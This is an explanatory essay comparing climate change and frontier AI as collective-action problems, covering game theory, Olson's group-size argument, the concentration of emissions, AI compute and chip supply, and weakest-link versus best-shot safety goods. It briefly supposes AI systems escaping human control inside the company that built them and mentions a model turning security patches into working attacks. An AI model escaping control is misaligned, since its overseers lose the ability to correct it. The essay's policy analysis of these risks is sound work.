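# Climate change and frontier AI as collective-action problems: billions of emitters and a handful of developers

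## What is a collective-action problem, and why are climate change and AI both called one?

In a collective-action problem, parties who each act in their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Climate change is the textbook case. Nearly everyone on Earth burns fossil fuels or buys goods whose production burns them. Most people would gain if total emissions fell, but hardly anyone gains enough from cutting their own emissions to make the cut worthwhile. In recent years, some writers have described artificial intelligence (AI) development in the same terms. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached, might all prefer a slower and more careful industry-wide pace, but each has reason not to slow down as long as its rivals don't. However, there are very few such companies, and economists have argued since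 the 1960s that the number of parties strongly affects whether they can act together.

### Externalities, public goods and the commons

An externality is an effect of an activity on other people that the activity's price doesn't include. A power company that burns coal pays for the coal and its workers but not for the harm its smoke does downwind, so it burns more coal than it would if it had to pay for that harm too.

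A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. National defence and weather forecasts are standard examples. Because nobody can be excluded, people are tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Economists call fish stocks and groundwater basins common-pool resources. It is hard to keep people away from these too, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for every other boat. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without dangerous warming is a common-pool resource that each emitter uses up, and the stable climate that results from restraint is a public good.

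The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource because each user gains from using more and bears only part of the damage. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a pasture open to all, where every herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. War, poaching and disease may keep the herds within what the land can support for centuries. Once those checks weaken, the herdsmen ruin the pasture, even though each is acting sensibly for himself.

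Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 15 of damage to the grazing, spread evenly among them. An owner who adds a cow gains 10 and bears only 1.5 of the damage, so he is 8.5 better off. But if all ten add a cow, each gains 10 from his own and loses 15 from the combined damage, which leaves everyone 5 worse off. Even then, no herdsman can improve his own position by removing only his cow.

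The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career showing that people can sometimes save a commons without a government, which many readers had thought impossible. She and her colleagues reviewed hundreds of field studies of shared resources. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how; of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. The groups that governed themselves limited who could use the resource, kept watch on one another and punished rule-breakers locally.

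Her team also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. Game theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens into the shared resource, although it would have earned considerably more by putting in 36. Participants put in even more than predicted when they could not talk to each other, and overuse fell when they could. Hardin's result therefore describes strangers who cannot communicate, make rules or check on one another, but many people who share a real commons are not in that position.

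### Olson's claim about small groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. He wrote that rational and self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless their group is quite small, or someone coerces them or rewards them separately for helping. Ostrom later noted that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

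In Olson's account, a member will pay for the whole good if her own benefit from it exceeds its cost. Say the good costs 20 and is worth 100 to the group. With four equal members, each receives 25, so any one of them would gain even by paying the entire bill. With ten, each receives 10, so nobody will pay alone, but a few could split the cost and still profit. Each can also see whether the others are contributing, so they have something to bargain over. Olson thought the outcome in groups of this intermediate size was indeterminate. With a million members, each receives 0.0001, and nobody would notice if one of them refused to pay. The cost of organising also rises with the number of people who have to agree.

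The division of the benefit matters as well as the number of members. If one of the ten members receives 30 of the 100, that member will pay the full 20 and the other nine will ride free. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Even then, the group gets less of the good than would be best for it, because the paying member stops buying once her own gain from another unit no longer covers its cost.

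Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, thought the empirical research pointed the opposite way to Olson's claim about group size, since larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them. The worked example above also favours Olson by keeping the total benefit at 100 however many people share it. With a pure public good, newcomers take nothing from existing members, so the total benefit grows with the group and each person's gain need not shrink. Olson conceded in a footnote that a single member might then supply a very large group with a little of the good, but he regarded the case as empirically trivial. His claim is best treated as a hypothesis to test. Whether it holds may depend largely on how unequal the members are, and on whether the outcome is determined by their combined effort, the smallest individual effort or the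 largest.

### Four games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes the problem two parties face more precisely. Suppose A and B each decide whether to restrain themselves. There are four possible outcomes, and the kind of problem they face depends on how each party ranks them. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) used these rankings in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* to sort conflicts between states, distinguishing the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken and deadlock. The numbers below are A's rankings, from 4 for best to 1 for worst, with deadlock in its usual form. B's rankings are the same with the roles reversed.

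| Game | Both restrain | Only B restrains | Only A restrains | Neither restrains | A's order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | only B, both, neither, only A |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | both, only B, neither, only A |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | only B, both, only A, neither |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | only B, neither, both, only A |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each decide whether to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. A promise to keep quiet does not help unless breaking it carries a penalty.

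The stag hunt is easier to solve. Hunters who work together can trap a stag, but if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Nobody wants to leave as long as the others stay, so the obstacle is doubt about whether they will. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A crash is the worst result for both, so each has a reason to swerve, but also a reason to convince the other that they never will.

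The table includes deadlock because people easily mistake it for the prisoner's dilemma. In both cases, outsiders see two parties who refuse to restrain themselves. In deadlock, however, both parties prefer that outcome to mutual restraint, so no agreement could make both better off, and they do not have a collective-action problem as defined here. Oye repeated a warning from another scholar, Harrison Wagner, that analysts who see conflict should suspect deadlock before trying to explain why the parties missed a common interest. This warning also applies to AI. If two developers would both rather race than both slow down, they have no common interest in slowing down, and any harm they do to the public is an externality that outsiders would have to correct.

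The game can change if a player ranks the outcomes differently. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, showed how switching the order of outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the table, A only has to swap two outcomes, so that it prefers joint restraint to being the only one who doesn't hold back. A fine, a cheaper alternative or new evidence of danger could cause that change.

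### From carbon to AI

Carbon emissions closely fit the standard description of a collective-action problem. Whoever burns the fuel gets the heat, transport or revenue, while the carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and contributes to warming that affects everyone. Anyone who cuts back bears the full cost but receives only a tiny share of the benefit. Governments face the same problem, although their shares are larger, and each can hope that the others will make the cuts.

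Frontier AI is put in the same class because it has a similar split between who gains and who bears the risk. The profits would go largely to the developer and its investors, but the feared harms would reach beyond its customers. These include new biological weapons, attacks on power grids and banks, and systems that escape human control. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and removes little of the danger, because the others carry on. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (Just Security, 2023), adds that governments face similar pressure, since most fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. Whether frontier AI is also a commons, with a shared resource that can be overused like a pasture, is a separate question.

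Some direct comparisons of the two problems stress their similarity. An article in *Resources* (2026), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, calls AI "climate change on steroids". It argues that both risks are global and perhaps irreversible, and that in both cases even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy. The main difference it notes is timing, since some experts expect the worst AI dangers within years, whereas the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away. The article concludes that legislators should set the limits, because without federal rules no company has an incentive to slow down. That claim about incentives is too strong, because a developer's owners and staff would also suffer in a catastrophe. The commons argument requires only that they bear a small part of the damage.

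Steve Newman drew a more mixed comparison in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023). He thought the two problems were similar enough for AI safety advocates to copy the climate movement's patience and the way it built organisations, and he expected both to need government action, up to and including international agreements. He also thought AI safety would cost a trivial amount next to the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system. But clean energy can now beat dirty energy on price, and he doubted safe AI would ever have such an advantage over unsafe AI.

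*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog essay, makes the sharpest case that the two problems differ. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The essay argues that climate change begins as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a stag hunt as the damage mounts, because countries deal with each other repeatedly, can see the harm, and gain less and less from polluting. It argues that AGI remains a prisoner's dilemma because using AI depletes nothing, a lead may compound, rivals cannot easily see each other's safety failures, and the first to build AGI may win permanently.

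The climate half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Mounting damage makes joint action more valuable to everyone, but a small country that keeps polluting while others cut back escapes most of the harm it causes, so it can still be tempted to free-ride. The fall in clean energy prices that Newman pointed to seems a likelier route to a stag hunt, because it makes restraint cheaper. On AI, *Why AGI is not like climate change* raises a strong objection to its own thesis: winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it has built, and racing makes that less likely. Developers who came to believe this would rank joint restraint first, so they too would be in a stag hunt.

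These two-player tables leave out the most obvious difference between the two problems, which is the number of actors. Billions of people contribute to climate change, while a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. According to Olson's entry in a dictionary of economics, *collective action* (2008), a member of a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, and a member of a group of a million gets a millionth. By this reasoning, AI developers should find restraint far easier than emitters do.

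Yet Olson also gave a reason for doubt in discussing firms that compete in one market. A lobbying group welcomes new members because they add to its strength and take nothing from the rest, whereas competing firms want fewer rivals. If firms try to restrict output together, a single firm that stays out can expand and take the gains. The arrangement therefore often needs every firm, which lets each one hold out for better terms. AI developers are in both situations at once, since all of them would benefit from avoiding a disaster and each would benefit from taking the others' customers. Their small number may help them agree, or their rivalry may wreck any agreement that leaves one of them out.

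## How many actors produce the emissions, and how many build the most capable AI?

Some of the difference between billions of emitters and a handful of AI developers comes from comparing the users of fossil fuels with the makers of AI. There are far fewer fossil fuel producers than drivers and householders, and AI has at least a billion users.

### Emissions by country

The world will emit about 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion. China produces 32% of the fossil emissions, the United States 13%, India 8%, the European Union 6%, Japan 2.5%, and everyone else the remaining 38% or so, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The top three emitters stay in the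 same order when methane and the other greenhouse gases are included. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) gives China 29.5%, the United States 11.1% and India 8.3%, and the six largest emitters together 62%.

Fossil carbon dioxide emissions are concentrated in a few countries. China, the United States and India produced just over half of the 2024 total, according to the *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database. It takes the 21 largest emitters to reach 80%, or 16 if the EU counts as one country. The smallest of the 21, Egypt, produced 0.74%. The remaining fifth came from nearly all the other countries, along with international shipping and aviation.

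A large emitter can change the world total by itself. If China cut its fossil emissions by a tenth, global emissions would fall by 3.2%, more than if Japan gave up fossil fuels altogether. Emitters form the kind of uneven group that Olson described, in which one member may have enough at stake to act alone.

The small emitters are harder to deal with, because each can truthfully say that its own emissions matter little. Countries that each emit less than 2% of the world's carbon dioxide together produced 32.8% of it in 2024, slightly more than China's 31.8%, according to The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026). The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. If every larger emitter stopped emitting tomorrow, the small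 emitters would still use up that allowance in about 12 years.

Newspapers regularly print the free-rider's argument about national emissions. Vowell, in *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, found more than 200 articles in 27 countries that cited a share of around 1% as a reason to cut emissions more slowly. Together, those 27 countries emit more than the United States and India combined. An individual's share is far smaller. EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.18 billion and its fossil emissions in 2025 at just under 40 billion tonnes, so the average person is responsible for about 4.9 tonnes a year, or roughly one eight-billionth of the total.

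### Emissions by producer

One company pumps the oil for a tank of petrol, another may refine it, a filling station sells the fuel, and a commuter burns it. A national inventory assigns the carbon dioxide to the country where the car is. The carbon dioxide could equally be assigned to the company that extracted the oil, which gives far fewer emitters.

The British think tank InfluenceMap estimates emissions by company in a database called Carbon Majors. It multiplies each company's output of oil, gas and coal by the carbon that the fuel releases when burned, then adds the company's own emissions from flaring, leaks and fuel use. It estimates cement emissions from the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off in the kiln. To avoid double counting, it excludes crude oil that a company buys from others to refine or resell.

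According to InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's fossil fuel and cement emissions in 2024. The number was 38 five years earlier and above 40 from 2005 to 2013. It has fallen partly because companies merged and partly because the largest ones kept expanding. Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel, so although a few companies produce most of the fuel, billions of people burn it.

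Most of the large producers belong to governments. The ten biggest companies are all wholly or mainly state-owned and account for 27.6% of global emissions. The five largest state-owned companies (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Gazprom) account for 18%, compared with 5.5% for the five largest investor-owned companies, which include ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell. Of the 20 largest entities in the database, 16 are state-owned companies and another is China's cement industry, which InfluenceMap treats as a single producer. These 17 belong to nine countries, and eight of the 17 are Chinese. An agreement among the largest producers would therefore mostly involve the same governments that already negotiate over climate change, several of which depend on fuel sales for revenue.

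The number of producers needed also rises quickly with the share of emissions to be covered. All 166 active producers in Carbon Majors together account for 80% of fossil fuel and cement emissions, so going from half to four-fifths takes about 130 more producers. Smaller firms account for the rest. *The 2024 Global Oil & Gas Exit List* (2024), from the German environmental group Urgewald, covers 95% of oil and gas production with 1,769 companies, although some of those only transport fuel or generate power. Lawyers have used the Carbon Majors figures in suits against producers, but no producer is large enough to control the total, since the biggest, Saudi Aramco, accounts for 4.3% of it.

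### Who builds frontier AI

Five American companies stood out at the end of 2025 for the amount of compute they used. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers need to train AI models and run them for customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated each company's share in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), using company disclosures, financial filings and its own study of large data centres. It measured compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI processor) that would give the same processing power.

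| Developer | Compute in December 2025, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The intervals are wide, and Google DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI. Google and Meta don't reveal how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and their other businesses. Even so, no company in the group dominates the way China does among emitters.

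The explorer doesn't cover Chinese developers. The best known are Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Including them brings the total to about nine developers in two countries. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes both the United States and China as having a number of organisations near the frontier of AI capabilities.

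The companies that train the models often don't own the chips. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Some owners compete with their tenants, as Google does with Anthropic, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic.

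### The chip supply chain

The AI supply chain is most concentrated among the companies that supply the chips. Making an AI chip involves several steps, and few companies can do each one.

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Taiwan's TSMC is usually estimated to make around 90% of the most advanced processors, with Samsung and Intel far behind. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025.

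Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia's designs provide well over half of the world's AI compute, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Google holds a quarter of the world's AI compute, and about three-quarters of that comes from its own chips, so the Google chips in its own data centres must provide nearly a fifth of the world total. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

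Chip designers, fabricators and equipment makers depend on one another in a way that oil companies do not. A refinery that can't buy from Saudi Aramco can buy from another producer, but a chip designer that can't get advanced fabrication has no comparable alternative, and the fabricator in turn needs ASML's machines. This is why export controls have focused on chips and the equipment for making them. Stopping ASML's sales would not shut down AI, however, because the machines it has already delivered would keep working, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes processors for Huawei with older lithography equipment, at greater cost.

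### Why "a handful" keeps changing

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the front a company has to be. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 scores, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all had models above 155. A cutoff of 149, just below the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, would add at least three more companies: Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. The margins of error also overlap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had a range of 148 to 159, and the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 began at 155.

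Two trends affect the number of frontier developers in opposite ways. The first is the rising cost of staying at the front, which drives companies out of the leading group or keeps them from joining it. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A rival that matched it in 2023 and then stopped buying chips would have had 6% of OpenAI's compute by the end of that period.

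Meanwhile, the computation needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls, because developers find more efficient methods and later developers can learn from earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February 2025 after training that took about 33 trillion trillion calculations. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 got almost the same score with about 4 trillion trillion, an eighth as many. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with under a tenth of the training compute, although Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

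A few pairs of models can't establish a yearly rate, and they leave out much of the cost of development. OpenAI used most of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. A follower can probably skip some of those experiments because it already knows the goal is achievable and can read much of what the leaders have published. It may also train its model on the outputs of the leaders' models. Catching up therefore costs less than getting there first.

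### How far behind are the followers?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The gap looks smaller in Stanford University's AI Index, which found a 2.7% difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A lag of several months can amount to a small percentage difference when scores are bunched together near the top.

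Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter more for the spread of capability. Several of the best come from the Chinese companies above. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models at three months in October 2025, and at four months for January to May 2026.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on some tests than on others. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

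The shortest estimates of how far open models trail may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed by four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers sometimes end up in training data, so the private results are probably the better guide.

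Companies' own comparisons deserve the same suspicion. Moonshot announced an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3, in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, as reported by scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A lag in months can also understate the distance to the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index in June 2026. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model was at 60. All these comparisons also leave out models that developers use internally but haven't released.

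On present evidence, at least one developer outside the leading group matches its capabilities within four to ten months. Those capabilities reach the general public a little later. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If the leading developers agreed to stop at some level, others would probably reach it within a year, unless they had been relying on the leaders' work as a guide.

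### Counting at the same stage

The table sets the two problems side by side at matching stages.

| Stage | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | About 8.2 billion people | About a billion users of OpenAI's products alone |
| Production | 32 producers for over half of emissions, 166 for 80% | Five leading US developers and at least four Chinese ones some months behind |
| Narrowest point of supply | No single point; the largest producer accounts for 4.3% | One maker of the most advanced lithography machines, one dominant chip manufacturer, three main makers of high-bandwidth memory |
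| Governments with direct authority | 3 for over half of emissions, 21 for 80% | 2 for the developers, plus the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for key suppliers |

Counted this way, frontier AI is still more concentrated than emissions, but by much less than "billions against a handful" implies. At the production stage, about nine developers build the most capable AI, while 32 companies account for half of emissions. The difference is greatest at the stage of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers, where fossil fuels have no equivalent of ASML or TSMC.

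Which row matters depends on where the harm arises. With carbon dioxide, it arises almost entirely when the fuel is used, and producers matter because they decide how much fuel there is to burn. With AI, it depends on the danger. A system that escaped human control might do so inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it, so the short list of developers is the right one to look at for that risk. Misuse can involve many more actors, particularly with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with that much money and the technical skill to run the model could cause this kind of harm, which brings the number of relevant actors much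 closer to the number in climate change.

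## Does safety depend on everyone's total effort or on the least careful actor?

How much the number of actors matters depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, uses the example of a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, one lazy builder makes little difference. If the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

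### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it could also be the smallest contribution or the largest. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n parties, and X is the amount of the good that they all receive, the three forms are:

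- Aggregate-effort good: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link good: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot good: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The temptation to free-ride depends on the form of the good. Suppose there are five parties, a unit of effort costs 4, and each extra unit of the good is worth 3 to each party. With an aggregate-effort good, a party that adds a unit spends 4 and gets back 3, so it doesn't add one, although the five together would receive 15. With a weakest-link good, all five have to add a unit to raise the level by one. That would cost them 20 and bring them 15, so they are right not to do it. Each party's own calculation (3 against 4) matches the group's (15 against 20) because no party can benefit from a higher level without contributing to it. If the extra unit were worth 5 to each party, each would be willing to contribute if the others did too.

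With a best-shot good, one party's effort is enough for everyone, so each would rather leave it to someone else, and several small efforts don't add up to a large one. Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link goods are underprovided less than usual and best-shot goods more than usual. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports strong confirmation of this prediction in experiments where people contributed in turn.

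Effort on a weakest-link good can still get stuck at a low level. Nobody gains by doing more than the least active party, so if everyone expects an effort of 0.2, everyone makes an effort of 0.2. In Varian's model, any shared level of effort is stable, from zero up to the most that the least interested party would choose. This is a stag hunt. In the model, the problem disappears when one party acts first and the other can see what it did. AI developers rarely have that advantage because they can't see much of their rivals' safety work.

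As identical parties join, the ideal amount of an aggregate-effort good rises but the amount they actually supply stays the same, so the shortfall grows. With a weakest-link good, adding identical parties changes nothing. But if the parties differ, each newcomer may be the one that finds effort hardest, and Varian shows that such systems become less reliable as they grow. So for weakest-link tasks, having few AI developers helps mainly because it is less likely that any of them is careless.

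Later economists refined the classification. Todd Sandler has worked with intermediate forms, such as the weaker-link good, where the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still help. Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applied the classification to relations between countries, with chapters on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, and added one on mutual restraint, where countries have to agree on what not to do.

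The three forms also differ in whether it makes sense to help the parties that do least. For a best-shot good it doesn't, and the money should go to whoever is most likely to succeed. For an aggregate-effort good, it makes sense only if those parties can produce an extra unit more cheaply than others can. For a weakest-link good, helping them may be the only way the leaders can improve the result.

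Smallpox eradication is the standard example of the last case. As long as the disease survived anywhere, countries that had eliminated it still had to vaccinate. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett cites estimates that eradication was worth $1.35 billion a year to the world, including $350 million to the industrial countries. International assistance totaled $98 million. The long-run benefits were worth about 459 times that amount, yet the campaign nearly failed, and countries gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required of them. So countries may not pay to help laggards even when the return is excellent.

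### Five developers, one of them careless

Suppose five developers make safety efforts of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the most anyone could do. The table shows how safe the outcome is under each form, and how that changes if either the careless developer or one of the careful ones improves.

| Efforts | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
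| The careless developer rises to 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One careful developer rises to 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If safety were a pure weakest-link good, the four careful developers would be wasting any effort above 0.2, and the theory predicts that they would cut back to that level. Developers that keep doing more than their least careful rival must benefit from the extra effort, perhaps through fewer accidents of their own or more trust from customers. This is one reason to doubt that AI safety depends only on the least careful developer.

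Careful developers can have accidents too. Suppose five developers are independent sources of risk. Four of them each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the fifth has a 10% chance. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or 86.5%, which leaves a 13.5% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the four careful developers all halve their risks, the total falls to 11.8%. If only the careless one halves its risk, the total falls to 8.7%. Making the four careful developers perfectly safe would still leave a 10% risk, while bringing the fifth up to their standard would leave 4.9%.

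Independent risks like these combine much more like a sum than a minimum. The five risks add up to 14 percentage points, slightly more than the true figure because the sum double-counts periods in which two catastrophes happen. The careless developer accounts for 10 of the 14 points. The number of developers also matters. Fifteen developers with a 1% risk each would produce a 14.0% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance from these five.

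Whether risks add up can also change the game that developers are playing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers two developers that each decide whether to let AI improve itself. A developer that goes ahead gains 1, but creates a risk that lowers both developers' payoffs by r. If both hold back, each gets 0.

Suppose the risks add up and r is 0.75. A developer that goes ahead alone gets 0.25 and leaves its rival with −0.75, and if both go ahead, each gets −0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If instead a second developer adds no further danger and r is 1.5, going ahead alone brings −0.5, so neither wants to be first. But once one has gone ahead, the other gets −1.5 by staying out and −0.5 by joining, so the game is a stag hunt.

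The second case matches a common argument for racing, that somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, so a developer may as well have the benefits. The argument works only if one more developer adds no risk, but in the five-developer example, a sixth developer with a 10% risk would raise the total risk from 13.5% to 22.2%.

### Climate change takes all three forms

Cutting emissions is an aggregate-effort task. A careless country does harm only in proportion to its emissions, and others can make up for it, at a cost. But Barrett notes that in such tasks, more effort by one country often leads to less by others. When one country cuts pollution, others may have less reason to cut theirs, and some of the polluting industry may move to them.

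With a tipping point, such as the warming that would make an ice sheet collapse, damage jumps if total emissions cuts fall short of a threshold. Suppose ten countries must each cut 10 units to avoid a collapse. The cut costs each country 20, and a collapse would cost each of them 50. If the other nine make their cuts, the tenth will too, because paying 20 is better than losing 50. No country is tempted to free-ride, as long as they all trust each other and know where the threshold is. Now suppose scientists know only that the required total is between 50 and 150 units, with every value equally likely. The tenth country's cut then has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the collapse. That chance is worth 5 to the country, much less than the cost of 20, so it is tempted to free-ride again.

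Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, needs only one actor. The economist Martin Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which many countries could afford. He called this a "free-driver" problem, in contrast to free-riding. The danger is that one country will do too much, because it wants more cooling than the others and can impose it on them. In his model, the world gets the highest level that any single country prefers:

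y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of cooling that country i would choose. If five countries with equal populations prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 units, the world gets 5, and four of them think that is too much.

Weitzman proposed requiring a supermajority vote for any increase in cooling. He suggested, somewhat arbitrarily, treating each unit of excess cooling as three times as harmful as a unit of shortfall, which would set the threshold at three-quarters of the votes. In the example, four of the five countries would support going from 0 to 1 unit, but only three would support going from 1 to 2, so the world would stop at 1. That level also has the smallest total loss, less than a quarter of the loss at 5 units. Weitzman admitted that the proposal was almost surely naive, since countries rarely accept binding votes.

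The free driver also gets its way only if nobody can undo what it does. Lehmann (2023) objected that Weitzman had ignored sanctions and counter-geoengineering, such as releasing gases that warm the planet. In *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, he modelled two camps, one that wants the world 2 degrees cooler and another that wants it 1 degree warmer. Without an agreement, they deploy 1.67 units of cooling and 1.33 of warming, and the temperature falls by only a third of a degree. Both would be better off agreeing to deploy just enough cooling to produce that third of a degree. The possibility of retaliation therefore gives even a determined country a reason to negotiate.

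### Which AI tasks depend on whom

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues applied the three forms to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). They treat developing common standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, because developers could move to countries that stayed out. They treat basic safeguards and monitoring as a weakest-link task, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, as a disease outbreak can. They suggest that breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, might be best-shot goods.

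This classification is short and tentative. It covers neither the security of model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to run a model) nor the pace of frontier development. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the few developers and governments with the most control over it. The five-developer example supports this concern, because most of its risk comes from a single company, and a general appeal for more effort could easily fail to reach that company.

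Published alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, comes closest to a best-shot good. If one laboratory discovers a better method and publishes it, the others don't need to rediscover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that such research has high upfront costs and large benefits for other companies, which is the usual argument for public funding. It also suggests that compulsory insurance through a shared insurer could make developers pay for the research jointly.

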